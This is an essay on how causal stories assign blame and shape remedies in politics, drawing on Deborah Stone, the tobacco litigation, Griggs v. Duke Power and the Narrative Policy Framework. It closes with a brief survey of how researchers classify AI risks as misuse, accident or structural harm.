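Each response depends on an assumption about how the harm came about. The threat of prison can deter only people who choose what they do. Training can help someone who lacks knowledge, but it makes little sense for someone who poisons people deliberately. An official who follows rules by rote will probably follow better rules the same way, so it makes sense to change the rules. None of these measures would affect an earthquake, so the government is left to help the victims.

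Politicians have a further reason to treat disasters as a matter for relief. In a 2009 study, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared county results in American presidential elections with federal spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the incumbent party for spending on relief but not on preparation, even though the study estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about fifteen dollars in later damage. That ratio suggests that much of the damage from "natural" disasters is avoidable, and so that some of it has an inadvertent cause. But as long as voters regard a flood as nobody's fault, they have little reason to ask whether someone neglected the flood defenses.

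Calculated risk has no row of its own in the table, and legal systems don't treat it consistently. A court may order a company that knowingly sold a dangerous product to compensate its customers, as it would for negligence, and also to pay punitive damages.

### Who caused it and who must fix it

The party that caused a problem need not be the one that has to do something about it, though so far the two have usually been the same. In *The culture of public problems* (1981), the sociologist Joseph Gusfield separated the question of cause from the question of who must act by studying drinking and driving, where the causal facts were hardly in doubt.

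According to the encyclopedia article *Drinking and Driving*, a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 is twice as likely to crash as a sober driver. The risk is ten times a sober driver's at 0.08 and hundreds of times at 0.15, a typical level for drivers whom the police arrest. Nearly everyone agrees that alcohol causes crashes, though risk-takers may both drink more and drive worse. Someone who accepts all of this could still support any of many remedies. The police could arrest more drivers, and legislators could raise taxes on alcohol or make bars liable for the customers they serve. A city could run buses after midnight or stop requiring new bars to provide parking, a rule that many American cities had for decades. Carmakers could build cars in which a drunk driver's victims are more likely to survive.

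American researchers and officials concentrated on the driver. *Making visible the politics and ethics of alcohol policy research*, a later review of the book, summarizes Gusfield's thesis that they had turned the subject into a "drama of individualism" about the "killer drunk". They blamed the crashes on the motorist's moral failings and paid much less attention to institutions and physical surroundings. Gusfield considered this a political and ethical choice that the evidence on alcohol did not require.

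Gusfield distinguished causal responsibility, a belief about how a problem came about, from political responsibility, the obligation to do something about it. A government has political responsibility for an epidemic that it did not cause, while a drunk driver who has causal responsibility for a crash may have no power to prevent other crashes. The distinction explains why the aspirin law could be fair without any finding of fault. Congress gave the companies political responsibility because they were able to do something about the problem. Gusfield also wrote of groups that "own" a problem, meaning that the public looks to them to define it.

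He found a second gap, between what officials declared in public and what they did from day to day. In speeches and statutes, officials portrayed the drunk driver as a moral offender, but the police officers, lawyers and judges who dealt with actual drivers often handled their cases as routine traffic matters. A remedy presented as punishment can thus become more like a fee in practice, so identifying the remedy a causal story has produced requires looking at both public declarations and daily practice.

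Philip Brickman and colleagues drew a similar distinction in psychology in 1982. Their article *Models of helping and coping* distinguishes responsibility for having a problem from responsibility for solving it. This gives four models, which can all be applied to a man who drinks too much. In the moral model, he got himself into trouble and can get himself out, so he needs only proper motivation. In the compensatory model, the drinking is not his fault but recovery is still up to him, and he needs power, perhaps through money, skills or a job. In the medical model, he is responsible for neither and needs treatment. In the enlightenment model, he caused the problem but is unable or unwilling to solve it, so he needs discipline from outside. The standard example of this last model is Alcoholics Anonymous, which asks members to admit both their faults and their powerlessness.

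The models concern people who have a problem, whereas Stone was mostly interested in people who cause problems for others. But the combinations apply reasonably well to organizations. The American Superfund law of 1980 makes companies pay to clean up toxic waste they dumped, which is the moral model applied to a firm. Many dumpers had gone out of business or could not be traced, so Congress also taxed the chemical and oil industries to pay for cleaning up abandoned sites. A chemical company that had never dumped anything was then helping to solve a problem that others had caused. Its managers could reasonably complain about the blame this seemed to imply. They had a weaker case against the tax itself, because justifying it required only that the industry as a whole could afford the cleanup and had profited from the products.

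A government can impose a duty on someone who did not cause the harm, so responsibility does not always depend on cause. Showing who caused the harm still helps an advocate, because people resist paying for damage they did not do. Without a culprit, the advocate has to overcome that resistance with some other argument.

### What experiments have found

Many things influence laws and lawsuits, so we can't tell from them whether a change in the presumed cause alone changes whom people blame or what they want done. Psychologists and political scientists have tested this on smaller questions.

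Psychologist Fiery Cushman tested how people combine cause and intention in online experiments published in 2008. In one story, Jenny is welding metal with a partner in a sculpture class. Cushman used eight versions, separately varying whether she wanted to burn her partner, whether she believed her action would burn him, and whether he was burned. When participants judged whether her action was wrong, they relied mainly on her state of mind. When they judged how much blame or punishment she deserved, they also considered whether she had caused an injury. Her belief had more influence than her desire, in line with Knobe's finding about the indifferent company chairman.

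In another of Cushman's stories, a runner sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, believing the rival has a fatal allergy to them. The rival is allergic only to hazelnuts. In one version he survives. In the other, the salad happens to contain hazelnuts, unknown to the runner, and the rival dies. Participants assigned the runner less blame and punishment when the hazelnuts killed his rival than when nobody died, although his intention and action were the same in both versions. Apparently people who see a death look for its cause, and once they have found an innocent one, they are more lenient towards the person who only tried to kill. This is good evidence that naming a cause can redirect punishment, even away from someone who deserves it.

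Outcomes may affect blame less when people compare cases. In experiments that Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery reported in 2019, each participant judged two people who had acted identically, one of whom had been unlucky and done harm. The great majority called them equally blameworthy. When separate groups judged the two cases, participants blamed the unlucky person more, largely because they inferred that he had been more negligent. The outcome affected punishment more than blame. Political audiences are usually like the separate groups, since they hear about the firm whose plant exploded but not about another firm that took the same risk.

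Shanto Iyengar, a political scientist, studied how people move from a description of a problem to assigning responsibility for it. He distinguished episodic news, which reports on a particular person or event, from thematic news, which describes a general trend or condition. About two-thirds of the poverty stories he found in American network news from 1981 to 1986 were episodic. In experiments published in 1990 and in his book *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), he showed Long Island residents a videotape of ordinary news items, including one about poverty. Some saw a thematic report on the rise in poverty across the country and cuts in federal programmes. Others saw an episodic report, such as one about families who could not pay for heating or a couple living in their car. He then asked them to explain in their own words what caused poverty and what would reduce it.

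Viewers of the thematic reports mostly held society responsible for poverty, while viewers of the episodic reports put more of the responsibility on poor people themselves. Viewers were also more likely to hold individuals responsible when the poor person on screen was black. For unemployment, however, Iyengar found that framing made little difference, because viewers blamed the economy whichever kind of report they saw. Framing seems to affect viewers most when they don't already have a settled explanation.

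The design was weak for the present purpose because the reports differed in much more than their account of the cause. In a 2008 experiment on prison sentences, Kimberly Gross used newspaper columns that argued for the same conclusion in either an episodic or a thematic way. The episodic column, about one woman's long sentence, aroused stronger feelings, which could move readers towards its conclusion. Setting aside this emotional effect, the thematic column was more persuasive. Iyengar's general finding therefore looks sound, but an episodic story is not always a mistake for someone who wants to change a policy.

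Lene Aarøe and Michael Bang Petersen came closer to testing the link between cause and remedy. In a 2014 study, they asked representative samples of Danes and Americans whether the rules for receiving welfare should be stricter for a man on benefits. Some respondents learned nothing else about him. Others learned that he was healthy, had never held a regular job and was not motivated to find one. A third group learned that he had always worked, had been injured on the job and was eager to go back. Without further information, Danes were more generous than Americans, as one would expect given their different welfare states. Once respondents had read one or two sentences about why the man needed help, the difference between the countries largely disappeared.

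These were reactions to an imaginary stranger, but Malhotra and Alexander Kuo studied a case where people had strong loyalties. After Hurricane Katrina, they asked several hundred Americans to rank seven public officials by how much blame they deserved for the deaths and damage. The question already assumed that bad weather was not the only cause. They randomly assigned some respondents to see only the officials' names and others to see their parties, job titles or both as well. In results published in 2008, respondents who saw party labels shifted blame towards officials of the other party. Information about the officials' jobs led respondents to make more principled judgments, giving more weight to who had been in charge of what.

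The experiment isolates the link between an official and his duties. Respondents needed to know what an official was supposed to do before they could judge whether he had failed, and without that knowledge many relied on party affiliation instead. The experiment also suggests a limit to causal stories in politics, because voters who dislike a governor may blame her first and then accept whichever account of the flood supports that judgment.

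### Remedies that come before diagnoses

These experiments all start with a cause and measure the reaction to it, which is the order a textbook reading of Stone suggests. But there is good reason to doubt that diagnosis determines the remedy in real politics, because a single cause usually permits several remedies and many advocates have chosen theirs before they look at the problem.

Stone supplied some of the best evidence for the first objection. She compared alcohol and car crashes, handguns and homicides, tobacco and cancer, and cocaine and overdoses. In each case a similar chain leads from the suppliers of raw materials through a manufacturer and a seller to a user, and the government could intervene at any point. Americans had traditionally held the drinker responsible for drunk driving and the gunman for a shooting. With tobacco they blamed mainly the smoker, then the manufacturer,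 and hardly ever the farmer. With cocaine they went after everyone from the user to the grower. She attributed these differences to the political strength of the groups along each chain rather than to the evidence about causes. Congress provided another example in 2005 when it passed a law shielding gun manufacturers and dealers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products.

The other objection comes from the study of organizations. In 1972 Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published a "garbage can" model, in which problems, solutions, participants and occasions for making a decision drift through an organization more or less independently. In this model, a solution is somebody's product, and that person is looking for a problem it might fit. The researchers simulated the process on a computer, with ten decision-makers and twenty problems passing through ten occasions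 for choice over twenty periods, under 324 combinations of conditions. The simulated organizations often made a choice before the relevant problems had reached it, or after those problems had moved on to another. Under most conditions, both kinds of choice were more common than choices that resolved a problem. A simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions, but anyone who has worked in a large organization will probably find the result familiar.

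Kingdon based his three streams on this model, and he found an American case that fits it well. Supporters of federal money for urban mass transit kept roughly the same proposal but changed the problem it was meant to solve. They first presented buses and trains as a cure for traffic congestion, then as a way to reduce pollution when the environment became a popular cause, and during the energy crisis of the 1970s as a way to save fuel.

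Dislike of a remedy can even lead people to reject the diagnosis. In an experiment the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay reported in 2014, Americans read the same scientific statement about rising temperatures, along with a proposed response. When the response was government regulation, 22 percent of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise as much as the statement predicted, compared with 55 percent when it was free-market technology. Democrats' answers did not depend on the remedy in this way. But Campbell and Kay found a similar reaction among liberals to a different issue, which suggests that the tendency is not limited to one party.

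So people in politics do not always settle the cause first and then derive the remedy. This is consistent with Stone's view that people choose causal stories strategically, since an advocate can hardly do that without a remedy in mind. But an advocate who already has a remedy still needs a causal story that supports it, and most stories do not. Advocates of mass transit could present it as a remedy for congestion, pollution and fuel shortages because people could blame all three on cars. They would have had more trouble if the public had blamed the fuel shortage entirely on Arab oil producers, because the obvious remedies would then have been diplomacy and drilling.

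The claim about fit also explains why the order in which the problem and the remedy appear matters less than it seems to. A legislator may start with children's deaths and look for a remedy, or start with a patent on a safety cap and look for deaths it could have prevented. Either way, she must persuade others that ordinary bottles contributed to the deaths, and her opponents can dispute that claim.

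A better test would hold the event constant while its presumed cause changed, and the loss of TWA Flight 800 comes close. The airliner exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people aboard. Many people suspected a bomb or a missile. President Bill Clinton set up a commission under Vice President Al Gore, and within a few months the government had committed money to machines that detect explosives in luggage. Aviation officials had wanted better detection since a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, so the remedy predated the crash, much as Kingdon would have predicted. But in 2000 the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that vapour in a fuel tank had ignited, most likely because of a short circuit. The following year the Federal Aviation Administration ordered manufacturers to review their fuel tanks for possible ignition sources, and in 2008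 it required systems that make the vapour in many tanks less flammable.

The same explosion thus led first to a remedy against saboteurs and then, once the accepted cause was a fault in the aircraft, to a remedy that bound manufacturers and airlines. This is roughly what Stone would have predicted. But the explosive detectors stayed in the airports after the sabotage explanation failed, and officials could still justify them by the bombing of Flight 103.

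## How accusers and defenders change the story

The explanation for Flight 800 changed from sabotage to a short circuit because investigators found new evidence. More often, explanations change because people with a stake in them push for different ones, and Stone noticed that they do so in predictable directions. Those who want government to act try to show that an apparent accident was caused by carelessness, or that apparent carelessness was a choice, while those accused push in the opposite direction.

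Stone also ranked the defences. The best is to call the harm an accident, such as the result of bad weather, because this blames nobody who could dispute it. The second is to blame someone else, which is riskier because that person will fight back. The third is to say that the harm was an unintended result of one's actions, preferably one that nobody could have foreseen. Admitting carelessness looks bad, but not as bad as having intended the harm.

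### Acts of God and acts of men

In February 1972, after several days of rain, a dam made of coal waste gave way above Buffalo Creek, a valley in West Virginia. The flood killed 125 people. The dam belonged to a subsidiary of the Pittston Company, whose representatives called the disaster an act of God. In law, a defendant is usually not liable for an act of God, meaning a natural event that reasonable care could not have prevented. A resident replied that nobody had ever seen God up there driving a bulldozer. More than 600 survivors sued, and Pittston settled in 1974 for $13.5 million.

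Both sides agreed that it had rained, but they disagreed about whether the people who piled coal waste across a stream should have allowed for rain. An accuser who wants to recast an accident as an inadvertent cause usually has to point to a precaution that somebody failed to take, as the survivors did.

The 2008 financial crisis prompted the same argument and a more sophisticated defence. In January 2010 Lloyd Blankfein, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, compared the crisis to a run of hurricanes in testimony to the commission Congress had set up to investigate it. The commission's chairman, Phil Angelides, answered that acts of God were exempt and that these were "acts of men and women". A year later the commission's majority concluded that people in banks and government could have avoided the crisis. Three members dissented and listed ten essential causes, starting with a credit bubble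 that had spread well beyond the United States. A fourth member dissented separately and blamed federal housing policy.

An explanation with ten essential causes is convenient for a bank, because no single firm could have produced them all. But the three dissenters were not defending their own conduct, and they had a good argument: house prices had also soared in countries with quite different banks and regulators. A complex story can therefore suit the accused and still be correct. A person's motive for telling it is a reason to check the evidence, but a poor guide to whether the story is true.

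### From the smoker's choice to the companies' secret

For decades cigarette manufacturers persuaded juries to blame smokers for choosing to smoke. They argued in court that everybody knew smoking was dangerous, so the smoker had accepted the risk. This was hard to reconcile with their public claim that nobody had proved smoking caused lung cancer.

Cigarette manufacturers began their public denials in January 1954, soon after researchers reported that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice. They published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, denying that there was proof against their product and promising to pay for research. The argument that smokers had accepted the risk grew stronger in 1966, when federal law began to require a warning on every packet. Campaigners had wanted the warning, but it also allowed a company's lawyer to argue that a smoker who died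 had read it several thousand times and knew the risk.

Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey woman who started smoking at sixteen, died of lung cancer in 1984. In 1988 a jury found her 80 percent responsible for her illness but still awarded her husband $400,000. It was the first time an American jury had ordered a cigarette manufacturer to pay damages over a smoker's death. An appeals court later overturned the award.

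Evidence about addiction, and then about secrecy, weakened the defence. In the year of the Cipollone verdict the US Surgeon General, C. Everett Koop, concluded that nicotine was addictive in much the same way as heroin and cocaine. Somebody who starts smoking at sixteen and cannot stop has made less of a choice than the jury supposed. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told a congressional subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Within weeks newspapers reported on internal papers that a paralegal had copied while working on files of Brown & Williamson, one of the seven companies. They included a 1963 memorandum in which the company's top lawyer wrote that it was in the business of selling "an addictive drug".

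Accusing the manufacturers of concealing what they knew was clever because critics could still accept that smokers had chosen to smoke. A buyer's choice excuses the seller only if the buyer knew what the seller knew. The accusation also moved the manufacturers into the intentional cell, at least for the deception, though the deaths remained closer to a calculated risk, as with asbestos.

The state lawsuits ended in November 1998 with the Master Settlement Agreement. Besides the $206 billion for the 46 states, the companies accepted payments that continue indefinitely and rise or fall with the number of cigarettes sold. Baumgartner and Jones cite the end of billboard advertising as a sign of how far the settlement was from routine policymaking. The companies also gave up advertisements on buses and trains, cartoon characters, branded clothing and paid product placement in films. They agreed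 to close their lobbying and research bodies, put millions of internal documents online and finance a foundation that discourages young people from smoking. In return, the states dropped their claims for past and future costs. Four other states, including Mississippi, had already settled separately for about $40 billion.

The companies admitted no wrongdoing, and the largest of them raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a packet on the day of the agreement. Smokers, the people they had allegedly deceived, therefore paid much of the bill. Within a year, juries in smokers' lawsuits in California, Oregon and Florida found that manufacturers had deliberately deceived their customers. In 2006, in a case brought by the federal government, the federal judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had conspired for decades to mislead the public. An appeals court had already ruled that the law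 the government was using did not allow it to recover the companies' past profits, so she mainly ordered corrective statements and a ban on descriptions such as "light" and "low tar". The states got far more money by settling, without any finding against the companies, than the federal government got by proving its case. A more damning story therefore does not always bring a heavier remedy, and the contrast suggests that the threat of an adverse ruling can matter more than the ruling itself.

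### Making intent unnecessary

Few accusers obtain internal documents that show intent. People who suffer discrimination at work, for example, rarely find a memo in which the employer explains his motives, so many of them could not prove their case if the law required proof of intent. One solution is to change what they have to prove.

Until 1965 Duke Power confined Black workers at its plant in Draper, North Carolina, to the labour department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in any other department. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act made employment discrimination illegal under federal law, the company began to require two aptitude tests, as well as a high school diploma, of new hires outside the labour department. By 1960, about 34 percent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. Willie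 Griggs and twelve other Black employees sued.

The lower courts did not accept an intentional story, although the date looks suspicious. The Court of Appeals found that the company had adopted its requirements without meaning to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), the Supreme Court left that finding alone but still decided for the employees. Chief Justice Warren Burger even mentioned evidence in the company's favour, such as its paying two-thirds of the tuition for workers who returned to finish high school. But he wrote that "good intent or absence of discriminatory intent does not redeem employment procedures" that hold back minorities and have nothing to do with ability to do the job. He read the law as Congress's attempt to address consequences. An employer could keep a requirement that excluded more Black applicants than white ones only by showing that the job called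 for it. Duke Power could not show this, because white employees hired before the rules had been doing the same work well without diplomas.

The law professor Robert Belton, who had practised in this field almost from the start of Title VII, credits *Griggs* with laying the foundations of disparate impact, which is liability for a practice that burdens one group more than another, whatever the employer intended. In Stone's terms, the harm was still inadvertent, but an employer could now lose without having been malicious or even, in the ordinary sense, careless. Griggs and his colleagues failed with the intentional story in the Court of Appeals and won with a milder one, so accusers do not always have to present a harm as intentional.

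Intent still mattered. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that a claim under the Constitution, as opposed to Title VII, requires proof of a discriminatory purpose. When Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, it allowed compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. Defenders can also challenge the rule itself, as President Trump did in April 2025 when he ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. The legal risk to an employer whose tests exclude Black applicants today, as Duke Power's did, depends partly on who runs the agencies.

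### What decides the contest

Stone thought a causal story was more likely to prevail if the people telling it were prominent and had access to the media, and if it agreed with widely held values and the mood of the country. It also helped if its implied remedy took little power or wealth from anyone.

Both sides in the tobacco dispute benefited from access to the media. The manufacturers could buy space in 400 newspapers in a single week. The paralegal had no such budget, but once reporters and a sympathetic professor had his documents, the companies could not use their money to regain control of the story. Money can put a claim before the public, but what other people find out can still discredit it.

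Agreement with the audience's values probably matters more. Van Ostaijen and Jhagroe (2015) introduce an interview with Stone, *Get those voices at the table!*, by describing her view of politics as bargaining over values and ideas, in contrast to rational decision-making. Later research on political storytelling supports her. Crow and Jones (2018), in *Narratives as tools for influencing policy change*, report that people respond better to stories that fit what they already believe, and that this is one of the most consistent results in the field. They warn advocates not to assume that facts alone will persuade an audience, or that a moving and authentic story will persuade any compassionate listener, because people filter both through their existing beliefs.

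Tobacco reformers faced an audience that strongly believed in personal choice, so in the 1990s they talked more and more about children. David Kessler, who headed the Food and Drug Administration, called smoking a pediatric disease because most smokers begin in their teens. Presenting children as the victims let reformers make their case without arguing against personal choice, since Americans who thought adults should be free to smoke could still want to protect a fourteen-year-old.

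Stone gave courts and science a separate role, since societies rely on both to judge causal claims and both have standards that advocates cannot meet through rhetoric alone. A court can also force a company to open its files. Minnesota's lawsuit against the cigarette manufacturers brought out tens of millions of pages. But courts and scientists often need to establish different things about a cause. An epidemiologist can show that smoking multiplies the rate of lung cancer in a population without being able to tell which patients would have stayed healthy if they had never smoked. A plaintiff has to show that smoking caused her own cancer, and this difference helped protect the manufacturers for forty years.

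### Officials who want to avoid blame

Campaigners use causal stories to get something done, while politicians often use them to avoid blame. R. Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that elected officials care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. For example, a senator who closes one hospital and opens an identical one elsewhere will hear mainly from people near the one that closed.

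Weaver listed eight ways politicians can avoid blame. They can find a scapegoat or redefine the issue, both of which are causal stories in Stone's sense. They can also keep the issue off the agenda, pass the decision to someone else or support a rule that limits their own choices. Congress used the last two in 1988 to close military bases. An independent commission drew up a list, and members could reject only the list as a whole. A congressman who lost the base in his district could truthfully tell voters that the commission had chosen it.

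In a 2011 book, Christopher Hood, a British scholar of public administration, argued that blame requires people to believe both that a harm was avoidable and that a particular person or body was responsible for it. An official can dispute the first belief by arguing that nobody could have prevented a flood, or the second by arguing that flood defences belong to another department. Hood distinguished these arguments, made after a harm, from two precautions officials can take beforehand: arranging who will hold responsibility and adopting procedures that leave little room for judgment. For example, a social worker who has completed a risk form can point to it if a child dies, whether or not it helped protect the child.

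This fills a gap in Stone's account, which concentrates on argument. Anyone who studies only the speeches after a disaster will miss the officials who, years earlier, divided up responsibilities in a way that would protect them from blame. Like the social worker with the form in the mechanical cell, these officials can say they were following a rule, but they may have helped to design it.

In a 2009 article, Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell used the term "crisis exploitation" for the deliberate use of a crisis to change support for officeholders or policies. They drew on fifteen disputes that followed crises such as Hurricane Katrina, the 2002 Elbe floods and the 2004 Madrid train bombings. In each case they looked at how incumbents and critics argued over the event's seriousness and causes, and what then happened to the leaders and the policies.

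They saw two contests happening at once. In one, critics try to damage an incumbent, who tries to avoid the damage or even come out stronger. In the other, people who want to change a policy face people who want to keep it. The two contests can end differently. A minister can resign while the policy survives, and a government can save itself by dropping a policy it recently defended.

Chancellor Gerhard Schröder gained politically from the Elbe floods. He was behind in the polls when the river inundated eastern Germany a few weeks before a national election. He went to the flooded towns in rubber boots and promised generous aid, and his coalition narrowly stayed in power. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller later estimated that his party's vote share in the affected districts was about seven percentage points higher than it would have been otherwise. Few people asked who had allowed building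 on the flood plain, and as long as the public blamed the disaster on rain, Schröder could take credit for helping.

Bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 190 people three days before Spain's general election of March 2004. Ministers quickly blamed ETA, the Basque separatist group, against which they had taken a hard line. The evidence soon pointed to Islamist militants, and critics connected the attack to the government's unpopular support for the war in Iraq. Everyone agreed that the bombing was intentional, so the argument was about who had done it and what might have provoked them. The ruling party lost the election. Many voters seem to have resented the government's insistence on blaming ETA more than any failure to prevent the attack.

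Boin and his colleagues concluded from such comparisons that leaders tend to do better when the cause appears to lie outside government and when they already have political goodwill as the crisis begins. They also concluded that long-serving leaders are more vulnerable, because they can be blamed for years of neglect, and that an inquiry by experts is safer for leaders than one by parliament. These conclusions are plausible, and Stone would have expected an outside cause to matter. But fifteen chosen cases, each with a different mix of circumstances, are better for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them, and the researchers presented their work as the foundation of a theory.

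### Counting causal stories

Testing claims like these requires turning stories into data. The most sustained attempt is the Narrative Policy Framework, which a group of American political scientists, some of whom taught at Idaho State University, began to develop in the 2000s. In *The Portneuf School of Narrative*, McBeth, one of the founders, recalls that postmodern ideas appealed to his department in the 1990s. He names Stone's textbook as one of the two works that most shaped the framework. The group kept Stone's interest in stories and added hypotheses and statistics.

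The framework separates a story's content, which is specific to a subject such as climate change, from its form, which is supposed to be comparable across subjects. Crow and Jones describe four elements of form. The setting includes the laws, places and evidence assumed in the story. The characters are victims, villains who harm them and heroes who promise relief. The plot connects the characters, and the moral is what the audience is meant to do. Researchers who use the framework often add the causal mechanism, borrowing Stone's four types.

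In a typical study, coders read press releases or speeches and use a codebook to record details such as who is portrayed as the villain and whether the harm is portrayed as intentional. They would code "The power company knowingly poisons our river" as an intentional cause with a company as villain. Once several hundred documents are coded, a researcher can check whether the losing side in a dispute names more villains than the winning side, or whether either side changes its causal story after a court ruling.

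One early study followed two interest groups in a long quarrel over land and wildlife around Yellowstone National Park. McBeth and three colleagues coded 105 documents the groups issued over eight years. They expected a group that thought it was losing to tell stories that drew more people into the fight, and a group that thought it was winning to keep the fight small. The study supported five of their seven hypotheses.

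A 2013 study examined Cape Wind, a plan for a wind farm off the coast of Massachusetts. Supporters of the project mostly presented themselves as heroes, while opponents focused more on describing villains. The supporters were ahead at the time, and Crow and Jones cite the study as evidence that emphasizing heroic action and playing down the opposition looks like a winning strategy. The developer abandoned the project in 2017. Heroic stories may help for a while, or people who are already winning may be more likely to tell them, and a correlation between storytelling style and success isn't enough to establish which explanation is right.

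The findings about villains matter most for Stone's argument, because an accuser who presents a harm as intentional creates a villain. Crow and Jones report that villains have inconsistent effects, sometimes dividing an audience and often influencing opinion only indirectly, whereas people who like a story's hero tend to agree with the story. An advocate who makes an accusation harsher may therefore lose some listeners. *The Blame Game*, a chapter by Shanahan, Adams and colleagues (2014), examines how persuasive the intentional story is.

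All such counts depend on two people reading the same press release the same way. The simplest check is the percentage of documents on which they agree, but this can flatter them. Suppose that two coders sort 100 stories into inadvertent and intentional causes. Each of them puts 80 stories in the first group and 20 in the second, and they agree on 88 of the 100. If they had merely assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed about

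0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, asks how much of the remaining room for agreement they filled:

(0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.63.

Klaus Krippendorff, who wrote a standard textbook on content analysis and devised a closely related coefficient, advises researchers to rely on values above 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. By that standard, the two coders should rewrite their codebook, even though they agreed on 88 percent of the stories.

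Agreement between coders also depends on what they are coding. Most readers can tell whether a press release mentions a victim. Deciding whether a cause was inadvertent or intentional is harder, particularly when a company foresaw a harm it did not want, and a codebook has to stipulate how to code such cases. Coders can then agree closely because they are following the same rule, which makes the data reliable but doesn't show that other readers would understand the stories the same way. Agreement on the causal mechanism itself is therefore more useful than an average over all the elements, which can hide poor agreement on the hardest one.

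### Two criticisms

Carol Bacchi, a political scientist in Australia, objects to the starting point of this research. Scholars of problem definition study how people argue about a problem and whose account prevails. Bacchi would start from the proposed policy and work backwards. Her usual example is a plan to improve women's pay by offering them training, which is based on the assumption that women lack training. Anyone who debates how long the courses should last has already accepted that assumption. Using a method she calls "What's the problem represented to be?", Bacchi asks what assumption a proposal rests on, where it came from and what it leaves unexamined. She is less interested in advocates' aims than in ideas so familiar that nobody has to argue for them.

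Her method reveals features of the tobacco settlement that a study of the accusations would miss. The ban on cartoon characters and the foundation for young people address smoking chiefly as a problem of children and advertising. The payments to the states were set up to continue indefinitely, on the assumption that companies would keep selling cigarettes. The attorneys general and the manufacturers disagreed bitterly about who had lied, but although cigarettes kill a large share of the people who use them as intended, by 1998 neither side was proposing to take them off the market.

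A defender of Stone can accept all of this, because the two approaches answer different questions. An assumption that both sides share cannot explain why one side won. For that we need to know what they disagreed about, and causal stories are a good place to look. Bacchi's method also depends heavily on the analyst, since the same proposal may rest on dozens of assumptions and two careful readers can pick different ones. In international relations, some scholars have a related objection to causal analysis, because they dislike its political consequences. Kurki and Suganami's *Towards the politics of causal explanation* argues that the politics of looking for causes is more complicated than these critics allow, and that scholars have not examined it well. The tobacco case supports their argument, since manufacturers gained from doubt about the cause and campaigners gained from knowledge of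 it.

The other criticism is that a theory about stories is hard to refute. Paul Sabatier, an influential American scholar of policymaking, argued in 1991 that his field should stop describing policy as a series of stages, in large part because that description was not a causal theory. He later urged theorists to be clear enough to be proved wrong. Stone's work is an obvious target. *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change* (Warnement, 2015) quotes a passage from her textbook in which she writes that in politics "causal theories are neither right nor wrong". She was describing how political actors use causal theories, but a critic might say the same of her own, because it implies that a winning story must have agreed with the country's values, and the proof of that agreement is that the story won.

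Michael Jones and McBeth, who founded the Narrative Policy Framework, took this complaint seriously and titled their 2010 article "A Narrative Policy Framework: Clear Enough to Be Wrong?" The two hypotheses that failed in the Yellowstone study suggest that the answer can be yes. Stone's claim about direction is testable in the same way. A researcher could code the statements of accusers and accused across many disputes, and it would count against the claim if the accused moved towards intention as often as away from it. Her claim about values could be tested by measuring the public's values before the dispute is over.

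The claim that the accepted story determines the remedy is harder to defend. Kessler's ruling and *Griggs* both look like exceptions, though a supporter could attribute them to the limits of a statute or the wording of Title VII. Each explanation is reasonable, but with enough of them the claim would fit any outcome. To test it, a researcher would have to list in advance the legal obstacles that count, then look for cases where none of them was present and the accepted cause changed but the remedy stayed the same.

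## Misuse and accident as causal stories about AI

Researchers who classify AI risks ask nearly the same two questions as Stone: who or what caused a harm, and whether anyone intended it. Few of them, though, are trying to explain politics. They mostly define their categories in advance to help prevent harms, whereas Stone described claims that people make once there is a victim and someone to accuse. But the same words can serve both purposes. "Misuse", for example, is both a category of risk in policy papers and a defence that manufacturers plead in court.

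### Five classifications

By 2019 it was common to divide AI risks into misuse and accidents. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) defined misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly when they have a malicious motive, and accidents as harms from AI systems behaving in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car crashing because it misreads its surroundings. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought these categories missed a great deal because each concentrates on the last step in a chain of causes. They proposed also looking at structure, meaning the incentives and competitive pressures that surround a technology.

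Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the First World War to illustrate a structural cause. On one interpretation, which historians still dispute, the European railways helped cause the war because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish misuse, accident and structure by imagining that one agent had behaved differently. A less malicious user would have prevented the misuse, and a more careful engineer would have prevented the accident. If the cause is structural, changing one agent would leave the risk about the same.

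In 2023, the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell built a decision tree that sorts harms by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together, and whether they acted deliberately. If a technology has many creators and none of them is uniquely accountable, they classify the harm as "diffusion of responsibility". If the creators form a single group, the effects may be bigger than they expected, as when a research prototype spreads outside the laboratory, or worse than they expected, as when a popular product turns out to hurt people. The other branches cover criminals and states that use AI as a weapon, and creators who knowingly let it do harm while they pursue profit or influence. Critch and Russell call this last type "willful indifference". It is almost identical to Stone's calculated risk, which the other classifications don't treat as a separate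 category.

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of risks that other researchers have described. Peter Slattery and colleagues, who first published it in August 2024, coded each risk by entity (a human, an AI system or something else), intent, and timing (before or after deployment). The first version contained 777 risks from 43 earlier classifications. The sources attributed 51 percent of the risks to AI systems and 34 percent to humans. They presented 35 percent as intentional and 37 percent as unintentional, and did not make the intent clear for the rest. The database has since grown to more than 1,700 risks. These figures measure what researchers write about, which may be quite different from what happens, and a risk that appears in ten papers can be counted ten times.

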